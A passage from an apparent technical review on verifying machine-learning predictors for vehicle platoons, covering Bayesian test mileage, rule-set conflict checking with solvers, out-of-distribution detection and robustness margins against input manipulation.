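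θ/(1 − θ) · ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))ⁿ ≈ θ/(1 − θ) · e^((p − ε)n).

With θ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9 ≈ 2.11. Since ln 2.11 ≈ 0.747, the required distance is 0.747/(p − ε), or about 69 million miles.

The table includes two further cases calculated from the same formula, for priors of 50% and 95%.

| Prior confidence in the target | Fatality-free miles needed |
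|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With a prior confidence of 50%, the car must drive almost as far as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior. At 90%, the test only has to reduce the doubt from 10% to 5%. At 95%, the assessor has the required confidence before any test driving. The method is conservative about everything except the prior confidence, θ, so θ needs as much scrutiny as the mileage.

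With only this prior, no amount of fatality-free driving lets the assessor claim a failure rate below the target ε, because the assessor has not stated how likely such rates are.

### Where the prior comes from

The 90% confidence in the example can't plausibly come from road tests. Reaching 90% confidence in a rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ by conventional testing would take about 21 billion fatality-free miles, roughly 300 times the distance that was supposed to be enough with the prior.

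Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the car's design. A car might have a separate safety subsystem that can stop the car and doesn't use machine learning. If the subsystem is simple, engineers can verify it against its requirements. The assessor can then ask how many similar systems that passed such verification later proved free of safety faults. Simulated driving can add to the confidence, but the prior rests mainly on design evidence.

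The 2021 report *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that conservative Bayesian inference could make the required testing feasible if confidence in the vehicle is already relatively high.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this works for conventional aircraft software. Engineers examine the design and construction until they are, say, 95% confident that the system contains no faults. After n hours without failure, they can expect about 10n more. But here too, most of the confidence comes from the prior. Before any testing, a system with a 95% chance of having no faults already has at least a 95% chance of never failing. In the worst case, n failure-free hours raise the chance of surviving the next 10n hours only to about 96.4%.

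They combine this with "bootstrapping", which seeks confidence for one period of operation at a time. If a system will run for 10⁵ hours in its first year, 10⁴ hours of testing may be enough to begin. Successful operation in that year then supports confidence for the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. Early users still bear more risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable.

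Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can currently obtain the necessary prior for machine-learned components. Developers produce these components by experiment, and the components' internal workings are too opaque for the kind of examination that aircraft software receives. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend surrounding them with simpler guards that engineers can verify. A short rule set is easier to examine than a neural network, but finding no contradictions in the rules does not justify 90% confidence that they match how vehicles behave.

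### What a single failure does

All these figures assume a test without failures. If one fatality occurs in the example with θ = 0.9, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles under the conventional calculation, and from 69 million to about 1.56 billion miles under the formula of Zhao and colleagues.

The large increase comes from another part of the prior, the lowest failure rate that the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile to allow for events such as a tyre failure on a motorway. Before any fatality, this number has no effect on the result. After one, a good car has exactly this rate under the least favourable prior. A fatality would then be almost impossible for a good car, so seeing one is strong evidence that the car is bad. Raising the minimum to 10⁻¹² would reduce the distance to about 920 million miles, so after a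 fatality the assessor needs good evidence for the chosen minimum.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extend the method to classifiers with two kinds of error. Their example is a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned movement or intervenes, so it can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. They express both errors as shares of all decisions, whereas the FNR is a share of the dangerous cases only.

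They find that a less detailed log can lead to a more optimistic conclusion. Suppose the monitor makes one error, and the assessor has set a minimum for the total error rate but not for each type. If the log records only that an error occurred, enough further successes restore the assessor's confidence. If it records that the error was a false alarm, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero and never recovers. This is because the prior allows that a good monitor might make only the other kind of error, in which case a single false alarm proves that this monitor isn't good. That possibility remains when the log omits the type of error, but the calculation no longer accounts for it.

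The assessor can avoid the permanent zero by justifying a separate minimum for each type, for example with earlier tests of comparable classifiers. Either way, the assessor learns more from a log that records missed dangers and false alarms separately.

The monitor's errors can be hard to classify. If it allows a movement and a crash follows, it was clearly wrong, but if it intervenes and no crash follows, the intervention may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors can use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, but the reconstruction depends on a model of the vehicle and other road users. Behavioural assessment measures outcomes directly only when the predictor's verdict doesn't change them.

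### Matching the test to the use

A test supports a claim about future use only if its cases resemble that use. Engineers call the mix of situations that a system encounters in service its operational profile, and the tester has to draw cases at random from it. Suppose a predictor misses 1% of collisions on dry roads and 10% on wet ones. If 90% of the test collisions happen on dry roads, the measured FNR is 1.9%, but if half of the collisions in service happen on wet roads, the true FNR is 5.5%. Adding test cases with the same mix would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centred on 1.9%.

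The cases also have to be close to independent. Salako and Muhammad give an example with 50,000 monitor decisions under one set of driving conditions. If the monitor made ten decisions per second, these would cover 83 minutes of driving, and successive decisions would concern nearly the same situation. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that independence is at best an approximation and recommend checking how much the conclusion depends on this assumption.

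Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more fatality-free miles a car needs when it moves from city A to city B. With the same 90% prior, 69 million fatality-free miles in city A are just enough to claim that the car is as safe as a human driver there. If the assessor is certain that city B is no more dangerous for the car, those miles also support the claim in city B. At 99% certainty, the car needs another 19 million fatality-free miles in city B, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The 170 million exceeds what city A required because the assessor has no separate prior for the car's safety in city B and relies instead on the comparison between the two cities.

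## The case for judging a predictor by its rules

A test covers only the cases that someone ran. The rules determine the model's answer in every case, so an assessor who can read them can draw conclusions about platoons that nobody has simulated. Engineers first automated this kind of check for expert systems, which are programs that give advice based on rules written with the help of specialists.

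### The first rule checkers

ONCOCIN was an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment programmes. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), described a program that checked its rules. It was probably the first tool of its kind, according to Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*. Earlier developers had mostly looked for errors by running test cases, but as Suwa and colleagues point out, even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that a set of rules is free of errors. Their program looks for four problems:

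- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other applies whenever it does.
- Missing rule: a situation needs an answer, but no rule gives one.

The program collects all the rules that determine the same quantity, lists every combination of the values in their conditions, and checks which rules apply to each combination. In one example, seven rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan. They depend on three yes-or-no facts, which give eight combinations. The facts are whether the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation.

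The program found no problems in the four combinations where the blood counts were satisfactory. Of the four where the counts called for a lower dose, one had two redundant rules, one had two conflicting rules and two had no rule. One of the conflicting rules lowered the dose because of the blood counts and the other didn't.

Redundancy did no immediate harm in ONCOCIN, because the system stopped at the first rule that gave an answer. Suwa and colleagues warn that redundancy can cause errors in systems that add up evidence, as the Logic Learning Machine does. Suppose a class has two rules of equal relevance and one of them applies, so the class scores 1/2. If the rule that applies appears twice, the score rises to 2/3, although the duplicate adds no evidence.

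Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, call these problems symptoms of probable errors, which someone has to examine to see whether they are mistakes. For example, ONCOCIN's checker once proposed a missing rule for a combination of values that made no sense. This led the developers to notice that several of their yes-or-no facts were really different values of a single fact.

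Later tools also followed chains of rules, in which the conclusion of one rule is a condition of another. These checks can take a long time, because the number of possible chains can grow exponentially with their length. Still, Preece reports that two of these tools, KB-Reducer and COVER, found faults in systems already in industrial use. Each platoon rule leads directly to a verdict, so the rules don't form chains, and an assessor can find all their conflicts by comparing each collision rule with each no-collision rule.

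### A conflict in the platoon rules

In addition to the twelve rules for a packet error rate below 0.5, Narteni used the Logic Learning Machine to learn rules from 10,127 runs with higher packet loss. About 69% of these runs ended in a collision. Two of the high-loss rules conflict:

| Feature | No-collision rule | Collision rule | Both apply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | At most 8 | More than 3 | 4 to 8 | 5 |
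| Packet error rate | At most 0.605 | Above 0.575 | Above 0.575, up to 0.605 | 0.59 |
| Braking force | Any | −2 or lower | −2 or lower | −4 |
| Speed (km/h) | Any | Above 63 | Above 63 | 70 |
| Gap | Any | Any | Any | Any |

Braking forces are negative in this dataset, so −4 means harder braking than −2. The platoon in the last column satisfies both rules, so its verdict depends on the weighted vote, and therefore on the relevance of all the high-loss rules. Of the eight high-loss collision rules that Narteni lists, only the one in the table applies to this platoon.

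An ordinary test would include some runs where the rules conflict but would not reveal the conflict, because the tester would see only one verdict per run and mark it right or wrong. The simulations draw packet error rates evenly, so about 7.5% of high-loss runs fall in the range where both rules can apply, and some of those would also meet the other conditions.

Simplifying the rules could hide the conflict. Another high-loss rule predicts a collision when there are more than 3 vehicles, the braking force is −2 or lower, the packet error rate is above 0.605 and the speed is above 51 km/h. Narteni compares the wording of the two collision rules, gives them a similarity of 0.99 out of 1, and suggests that an expert could keep just one of such a pair. Keeping the rule that starts at 0.605 would remove the conflict, because the no-collision rule applies only up to that value. But then no listed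 rule would predict a collision for the example platoon. An expert should therefore look for conflicts before shortening a rule set.

### Checking every possible platoon

The twelve low-loss rules are simple enough to check completely. Their conditions use four thresholds for the number of vehicles, five for speed, five for packet error rate, two for braking force and one for the gap. Each axis has one more interval than it has thresholds, so the input space divides into 5 × 6 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 1,080 cells.

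All platoons in a cell satisfy the same conditions, so the model makes the same prediction for each. An assessor can therefore determine its prediction for every possible platoon with 1,080 checks, far fewer than the 9,873 runs from which the algorithm learned the rules.

Rules for both outcomes apply in 92 of the cells. These cells all concern platoons of exactly 9 vehicles, because every collision rule requires more than 8 vehicles and every no-collision rule allows at most 9. Of the 32 pairs of one collision rule and one no-collision rule, 7 (22%) overlap, compared with about 50% in the rule sets from Orange that Siala and colleagues examined.

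Another 55 cells have no rule. They form the following gaps:

| Vehicles | No rule applies if |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | – |
| 6 or 7 | Speed above 57 km/h, braking force −5 or lower and packet error rate above 0.425 |
| 8 | Speed above 57 km/h, braking force −5 or lower and packet error rate above 0.385 |
| 9 | Speed above 36 and up to 42 km/h and packet error rate above 0.365 |
| 10 or more | – |

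One no-collision rule covers part of these gaps. It applies to platoons with an initial gap above 7.485 m, a braking force above −8, a packet error rate of at most 0.475 and a speed of at most 78 km/h.

The gap for 6 to 8 vehicles deserves the most attention, because it contains fast platoons that brake hard with a poor wireless link. All four collision rules require more than 8 vehicles, so none can apply to these platoons. The software still gives a verdict from the closest rule, and a tester could now simulate these platoons to check that verdict. The cells differ in size and in how often platoons fall into them, so leaving 55 of 1,080 cells uncovered doesn't mean that the rules miss 5% of platoons.

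### Asking a solver

Listing cells quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. The fatigue data have 38 features, and even two thresholds for each would make 3³⁸ cells, or about 1.4 billion billion. A logic solver avoids listing them all by looking for contradictions that exclude many cells at once.

Siala and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a logical formula. For the conflict in the high-loss rules, this works as follows:

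1. Assign a true-or-false variable to each threshold. For example, A means "packet error rate above 0.575" and B means "packet error rate above 0.605".
2. Add background facts. Here, B implies A.
3. Add the conditions of both rules. The collision rule requires A, and the no-collision rule requires that B be false.
4. Ask the solver whether all of this can be true at once.

The solver returns a combination of values that satisfies the formula. An engineer can translate this into a specific platoon, such as the one with five vehicles at 70 km/h. If the engineer replaces the collision rule with the similar one that starts at 0.605, the formula requires B to be both true and false. The solver then reports that no solution exists, which proves that no platoon can satisfy both rules.

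The solver can check a safety requirement in the same way, by searching for a case that violates it. For example, the four joined platoon rules from "rules with zero error", before tuning, can be checked against the requirement "never accept a platoon above 60 km/h with a packet error rate above 0.3". The solver searches for a platoon above both limits that satisfies at least one of the four rules. Three of the rules have speed limits below 60 km/h, and the other allows a packet error rate of at most 0.295. No such platoon exists, so the requirement holds for every input, including combinations that never appeared in the data.

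If the requirement were "never accept a platoon above 60 km/h", the solver would find a counterexample, such as four vehicles at 70 km/h with a packet error rate of 0.2. This shows only that the rules and the requirement disagree, not that the platoon would crash, and an engineer has to decide which of them to change.

These formulas describe which rules apply. A formula for proving something about the final verdict must also include the weighted vote, which involves arithmetic. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes two further kinds of solver used for machine-learning models. SMT solvers combine logic with theories such as arithmetic, and mixed-integer programming solvers work with linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

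### Single trees and large ensembles

A single decision tree is easy to verify because its leaves are boxes that don't overlap. To check whether the tree ever labels a forbidden case "safe", a program compares the box of each "safe" leaf with the forbidden region. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and five features, this takes at most 5,000 interval comparisons.

An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so the program has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there are 32¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁰. Most are impossible because the leaves' boxes have no point in common, but the solver still has to rule them out.

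No known algorithm does this quickly for every ensemble. One can turn any SAT problem into a question about trees. A SAT problem is a list of clauses, such as "X is true or Y is false or Z is true", and the task is to satisfy them all at once. For each clause, one can build a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. With 200 clauses, the ensemble's total can reach 200 only if some input satisfies every clause. A fast method for finding any ensemble's highest possible total would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

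Marques-Silva warns against concluding that these problems are hopeless in practice. The simplex algorithm for linear optimization can take exponential time but hardly ever does, and modern logic solvers are also fast on many practical problems. Having few features also helps. With 20 thresholds on each of the five platoon features, there are 21⁵ cells, or about 4.1 million, and a computer could check them all however many trees the ensemble contained.

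Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2020), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, found their tool VoTE practical for verifying ensembles of up to 25 trees, each up to 20 levels deep, on data with few features. Siala and colleagues checked rule sets for conflicts and redundancy on a computer with eight processor cores, allowing one hour for each set. The sets from Orange had 175 rules on average, and finding every conflict took an average of 76 seconds. For Boomer, with 97 rules on average, it took less than a second. But the checks ran over the hour for 12 of the 127 Orange sets and 16 of the 180 Boomer sets. Proving a property of Boomer's combined verdict would be harder than these checks.

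### The asthma rule

The best-known case for reading a model's rules comes from medicine, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes it. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia much better than the traditional method, logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. But another model consisted of rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

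The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The model had learned how risky pneumonia was for people with asthma who received intensive care. The hospitals wanted to know who needed that care, and using a model with this rule could have led them to send patients with asthma home.

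Invented numbers show why the model could score well on tests despite the problem. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% without it, while 11% of other patients die. The test records come from the same hospitals as the training records, so the asthma patients in them also received intensive care. On these records, "asthma lowers the risk" is correct, and a model that has learned this rule scores better than one that hasn't. More records of the same kind would only confirm the result. The error would show up after the hospital started using the model, when asthma patients were sent home and their death rate rose towards 20%.

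The neural network had learned from the same data, so it had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what other dangerous patterns it contained, so they chose logistic regression instead, even though it was less accurate.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on pneumonia data. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features, and a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Experts can correct such a graph by hand without retraining the model.

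A consistency check would not have caught the asthma rule, because the rule need not conflict with any other. A solver could have found it only if someone had already specified that asthma must never lower the predicted risk. In this case, people had to read the rule and know enough medicine to doubt it.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she objects to the common alternative of training an opaque model and then explaining it with a second, simpler one. The explanation can't be completely faithful, since it would then make the original model unnecessary. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases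 those are.

Siala and colleagues provide some evidence for this concern. They generated anchors, short rules that explain single predictions, for four kinds of model and three datasets. Between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped. A model gives only one answer for each input, so at least one rule in each overlapping pair must be wrong about some of the inputs it covers.

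Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will commit another crime. A list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. In the pneumonia study, the readable model of Caruana and colleagues was also about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried.

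This reply to London's case for accuracy over explanation depends on the task. If a readable model is as accurate as the opaque one, a hospital gives up nothing by choosing it. If the readable model misses more deaths, the hospital has to weigh those deaths against the errors that people might find by reading the model. Developers can find out which case applies by training both kinds of model and comparing them on the same test. But as the asthma rule shows, a small advantage for the opaque model may come from a pattern that nobody would want it to use.

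### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that the model meets a specification, but the specification can be wrong or incomplete. The AI researcher John Fox wrote in 1993, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that formal methods are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards that will exist when people use the system. Corrupted data, user errors and incompatible software versions can also make a verified program fail.

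The problem is especially hard for learned models. If engineers could describe exactly which platoons collide, they could use that description instead of a predictor. They can usually specify only parts of what they want, such as "no conflicts", "no gaps" or "never accept this dangerous combination", and the asthma rule could pass all these checks.

Partial requirements can still be useful. For example, an engineer may not know the exact speed at which a platoon becomes unsafe, but may be confident that slowing down never makes a safe platoon unsafe, with everything else equal. To check this, the solver searches for two platoons that differ only in speed, where the model classifies the faster one as safe and the slower one as unsafe. Each counterexample reveals either a mistake in the model or an exception that the engineer hadn't considered. Even if the requirement is proved, the engineer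 would still need simulations or road tests to find the speed at which a platoon becomes unsafe.

Cost also limits what people specify and prove. MIRI cites IBM's CICS software project, which is often presented as a major success for formal methods, though only about a tenth of the system received this treatment. A small safety region is a good candidate for verification because it consists of a few thresholds and determines which verdicts the platoon relies on. Engineers could verify it completely even if the model behind it were too large to verify.

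### Rules that are hard to read

Even a model made of readable rules can be hard to understand. If two rules with different predictions overlap, a reader can't tell from either one alone what the model will predict where both apply. Someone who reads "no collision for at most 8 vehicles and a packet error rate of at most 0.605" may reasonably expect the model to predict no collision for every such platoon, but the collision rule could win the vote for the example platoon with five vehicles.

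According to Siala and colleagues, if no rule with a different prediction overlaps a given rule, the features in that rule are enough to explain its prediction, because changing the other features can't alter the final prediction. If one does overlap, the reader may need to consider many other rules to find a sufficient explanation. Such overlaps are almost universal in Boomer's rule sets, so people learn little about the final prediction by reading the rules one at a time.

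Single trees don't have this problem, but they often contain unnecessary conditions. Siala and colleagues call a condition redundant if removing it would leave the same inputs covered for each class. In one type of redundancy, other rules for the same class already cover the inputs that removing the condition would add to its rule. This type appeared in 175 scikit-learn classification trees, where it affected an average of 33% of conditions. In 135 trees from a tool that searches for optimal trees, the average was 10%. A reader could easily assume that all these conditions mattered. A solver can find and remove redundant conditions before anyone reviews the model, although this takes many minutes for some large trees.

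Reading a rule in isolation can also make it look wrong when it isn't. One of the twelve low-loss rules predicts a collision for platoons of more than 8 vehicles at 36 km/h or less. Other rules predict collisions for most platoons of this size at higher speeds, so this rule covers the slow ones. Read alone, it seems to suggest that driving slowly is dangerous, much as the medical rule suggested that asthma was protective. If a reviewer deleted it for that reason, slow platoons of nine vehicles would be left with only no-collision rules.

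Suwa and colleagues report that the doctors and engineers who worked on ONCOCIN found the tables of combinations much easier to interpret than a list of rules. A table of the 1,080 platoon cells would be too long to read, but a reviewer could go through the short table of gaps in a few minutes.

### People who see the model can still miss its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether transparency helps people use a model. Their experiments had 3,800 participants, many of whom estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw how the formula weighted each feature, while others saw only its predictions.

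Participants who saw a formula with two features were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when it was good. When the formula made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, people who could see how it worked were less likely to notice and correct the mistake than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overwhelmed them.

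This is good evidence against relying on a driver or doctor to catch a model's errors just because its rules are on the screen. It is weaker evidence against reviewing the rules before anyone uses the model. The participants judged one apartment at a time and were not necessarily experts, whereas a reviewer can spend days on a rule set, consult specialists and use a solver. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule under conditions more like a reviewer's.

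But a successful review doesn't show how many mistakes other reviews miss. An assessor could measure this by planting known errors in a copy of the rules, such as a reversed inequality or a speed limit 20 km/h too high, and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 12 out of 20, a report of "no further problems" is weak evidence that the original rules are correct. Even if they find all 20, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss is about 14%, and that bound applies only to the kinds of error the assessor planted.

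## Inputs unlike the test data: changed conditions and attacks

Behavioural and structural assessment differ most on inputs that resemble nothing in the test data. Test results don't show how the predictor will handle such inputs, but its rules still produce an output, which may be wrong. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for assessors, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) treat reliability in standard cases and robustness as separate risk areas, so good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other.

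### Beyond the limits of the platoon data

The Outside region accepts any platoon with a packet error rate below about 0.415 and a braking force below about 4,370 N. It comes from runs with 3 to 8 vehicles, packet error rates of 0.2 to 0.5 and initial gaps of 4 to 9 m, but it does not limit the number of vehicles or the gap. It therefore accepts a platoon of ten vehicles with a packet error rate of 0.3, as long as the leader's braking force is below the limit.

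The fuller simulation set, with packet error rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and larger platoons, contradicts this. One of the rules that Narteni learned from the low-loss half of that set predicts a collision for every platoon of more than 9 vehicles. The region also includes a platoon with an initial gap of 1.5 m, which counts as a collision before any vehicle brakes.

For platoons unlike those in the test data, the FNR of zero and the TNR of 0.34 no longer apply. The statistical bounds and any conformal guarantee also fail to carry over, since they assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A proof that the region never accepts a packet error rate above 0.415 still holds, because it depends on the region's thresholds and not on the test runs.

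An open-ended interval includes values outside the range of the data. One condition of the Inside region accepts any packet error rate up to 0.2125. The data start at 0.2, so the runs tested only rates from 0.2 to 0.2125, while the condition also covers 0 to 0.2, a range 16 times as wide. This extrapolation is probably harmless, because losing fewer messages should make braking safer, but someone has to state and defend that engineering argument. If a rule leaves out a feature, the interval for that feature is open at both ends. The same reasoning then suggests that extrapolation is risky in one direction, since a longer platoon or a smaller gap should make braking more dangerous.

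An engineer can bound the intervals by adding the limits of the data to the region. This doesn't change the FNR or TNR on the test runs, because those runs all lie within the limits. But the region can still contain untested combinations of feature values. Six platoon sizes and ten equal steps for each of the other four features give 60,000 cells, and the 4,744 runs of the 2021 study can occupy at most 8% of them.

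### Checking inputs while the system runs

With the data limits included, a monitor based on a safety region would check a platoon as follows:

1. Check that every reading is present and physically possible.
2. Check that all five features lie within the limits of the data.
3. Check that the platoon lies inside the safety region.
4. Accept the "no collision" verdict if all three checks succeed, and otherwise switch to a fallback.

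The third check needs the braking force, which nobody knows until the leader brakes, and by then it may be too late to widen the gaps. Assuming the hardest braking in the data, 8,000 N, doesn't help, because the Outside region would then reject every platoon. The leader could limit its braking to 4,370 N, but it may need to brake harder to avoid an obstacle. The four joined rules from "rules with zero error" are more practical because they use only speed, packet error rate, gap and number of vehicles, so the monitor can check them in advance. But even after tuning, they missed 2% of collisions on the test runs.

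The fallback also has to be safe. Narteni contributed to REXASI-PRO, a European project on self-driving wheelchairs. Its safety analysis calls for a watchdog that checks whether sensor data are available and plausible, and a dead man's switch that stops the wheelchair immediately. Stopping makes sense for a wheelchair in a corridor, but sudden braking can cause collisions in a platoon. A platoon would need a gradual fallback, such as slowly increasing the gaps between vehicles, and enough time to complete it.

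### Recognizing unfamiliar data from rule hits

The checks above look at one input at a time. De Bernardi, Narteni and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare whole batches of inputs instead. For each batch, they calculate the share of inputs that satisfies each rule, which they call the rule's hits. The method then has four steps:

1. Calculate the hits for 50 batches of training data, each with 5,000 inputs.
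2. Measure the distance between every pair of these batches. The smallest and largest distances define the normal range.
3. During operation, measure the distance from the new batch to each training batch.
4. Raise an alarm if most of these distances fall outside the normal range.

The simplest distance, the l1 norm, adds up the absolute differences. Suppose 40%, 25% and 10% of a training batch satisfy three rules, and the shares in a new batch are 30%, 25% and 22%. The distance is 0.10 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.22. In the platoon experiment the normal range was 0.02 to 0.12, so 0.22 would count towards an alarm. De Bernardi and colleagues use several distance measures and raise an alarm if any one of them meets the condition for one.

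For the platoon, the training runs had a communication delay of up to 0.4 seconds, and runs with longer delays counted as unfamiliar. The l1 norm detected every unfamiliar batch, while ordinary mutual information, another of the measures, missed 8%. This test is fairly easy, because a platoon that measures the delay could separate the two groups with a single threshold on that delay.

The jet engine data are more informative because they also show what happened to the predictor. The researchers trained it on one group of engines to predict faults, then applied it to three others, here called A, B and C.

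| Engines | l1 distance from training batches | Faults missed (FNR) | False alarms about faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training group | 0.09–0.20 | 22% | 18% |
| B | 1.16–1.40 | 27% | 18% |
| A | 3.16–3.26 | 99.86% | 0.03% |
| C | 3.16–3.26 | 99.88% | 0.04% |

The predictor classified almost every engine in groups A and C as healthy. The distances were largest for these groups, so the method would have given a useful warning. But it also raised an alarm for group B, where the predictor worked nearly as well as before. An alarm therefore means that the data are unfamiliar, but the predictions may still be good.

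The method needs many inputs. If a platoon recorded one braking event per minute, filling the first batch of 5,000 would take 83 hours. After that, each new input replaces the oldest one, so detection can be faster. On the engine data, one measure left its normal range only after at least 200 unfamiliar inputs. Smaller batches would allow faster detection, but with 1,000 inputs De Bernardi and colleagues saw many false alarms on familiar engine data. A single unusual platoon hardly changes the hits of a batch of 5,000, so the method can't replace the check on each input.

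It is also unclear how much the rules contribute. Standard detection methods did poorly on individual inputs but separated familiar from unfamiliar data perfectly when they used rule hits from whole batches. That comparison replaced the original features with rule hits and also replaced single inputs with batches. Averaging the original features over 5,000 inputs might have worked just as well.

*On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vasiliuk, 2025) argues against using the average to judge risk from unfamiliar inputs, because one rare failure can have severe consequences. The risk also depends on how many inputs a system processes. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar and a detector misses 5% of those. The chance of at least one miss is about 5% over 10,000 inputs and above 99% over a million.

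### Small changes that reverse a verdict

Rules have hard thresholds, so a tiny change to an input near a threshold can change which rules apply. For example, suppose a platoon has nine vehicles travelling at 50 km/h, with gaps of 5 m and a packet error rate of 0.3. Of the twelve low-loss rules discussed earlier, two apply, and both predict a collision. If someone falsifies the vehicle count and reports eight, neither of those rules applies, nor does any other collision rule, but at least two no-collision rules do. The verdict changes to "no collision", although the real platoon is the same.

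*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports attacks on many small decision trees of similar accuracy, using three datasets about credit and criminal justice. With one exception, the attacks reduced each tree's accuracy by at least 60%. The original features had been converted to yes-or-no values, so reversing one could represent a large change in a person's circumstances. The study also found that a variety of trees with similar accuracy can help, because developers can choose one that resists the expected attack.

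Measurement error can also move an input across a threshold without any attacker. Suppose a platoon's true packet error rate is 0.43, just above the Outside region's threshold of 0.415, and the vehicles estimate it from the last 100 messages. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.05, so the reading will often fall below the threshold. If the engineers can limit the measurement error to 0.05, they can accept only readings up to 0.365. No accepted platoon then has a true rate above the threshold. If the runs are spread evenly over the region, this stricter limit would reduce the TNR from 0.34 to about 0.26.

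### Proving a margin

Robustness verification asks whether any change within stated limits can reverse a verdict. For a single rule, the calculation is simple. Let uᵢ be the rule's upper limit for feature i, xᵢ the reading and sᵢ the largest error expected in that reading. The margin is

m = minᵢ (uᵢ − xᵢ)/sᵢ.

If m is at least 1, no combination of errors within their limits can take the platoon out of the rule's box. For the box's lower limits, the numerator is the reading minus the limit.

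One of the zero-error rules applies to platoons of at most 5 vehicles travelling at no more than 54.5 km/h. Suppose the vehicle count can be off by 1 and the speed by 3 km/h. For a reading of 4 vehicles at 50 km/h, the two ratios are (5 − 4)/1 = 1 and (54.5 − 50)/3 = 1.5. The margin is the smaller ratio, 1, so the rule certainly applies to the real platoon. At 53 km/h, the second ratio is 0.5 and the rule is no longer guaranteed to apply, although an ordinary verdict would be the same as at 50 km/h.

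Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, look for input changes that would turn a probabilistic rule-based model's unfavourable decision, such as a rejected loan application, into a favourable one. They point out that changes that barely cross the decision boundary are fragile, and that two inputs can satisfy the same rules but differ in how securely they do so.

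If several safe rules are joined by "or", one rule with a margin of at least 1 is enough. A weighted vote is harder to verify, because a small change can make a conflicting rule apply. One cautious check considers all the inputs that the reading could represent. It counts a "no collision" rule only if the rule covers all of them, but counts a "collision" rule if it covers any of them. If "no collision" still wins, no permitted change can reverse the verdict. If it loses, the verdict may still be stable, and a solver can search for a counterexample. The same search works for tree ensembles, where it covers only the leaves that the permitted changes could reach.

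The proof depends on the limits in the specification. A margin of 3 km/h offers no protection against an attacker who can report any speed, so the platoon would also need a way to authenticate its messages.

### Using the rules to detect attacks

Rules can also serve to detect manipulated inputs. Vaccari, Carlevaro and colleagues (2022), in *eXplainable and Reliable Against Adversarial Machine Learning in Data Analytics*, tried this, and Narteni reports the results in the thesis. They trained a neural network with an accuracy of about 95% and attacked it in three ways:

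- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts the features in the direction that most increases the network's error.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes the features with the most influence on the output.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change that reverses the verdict.

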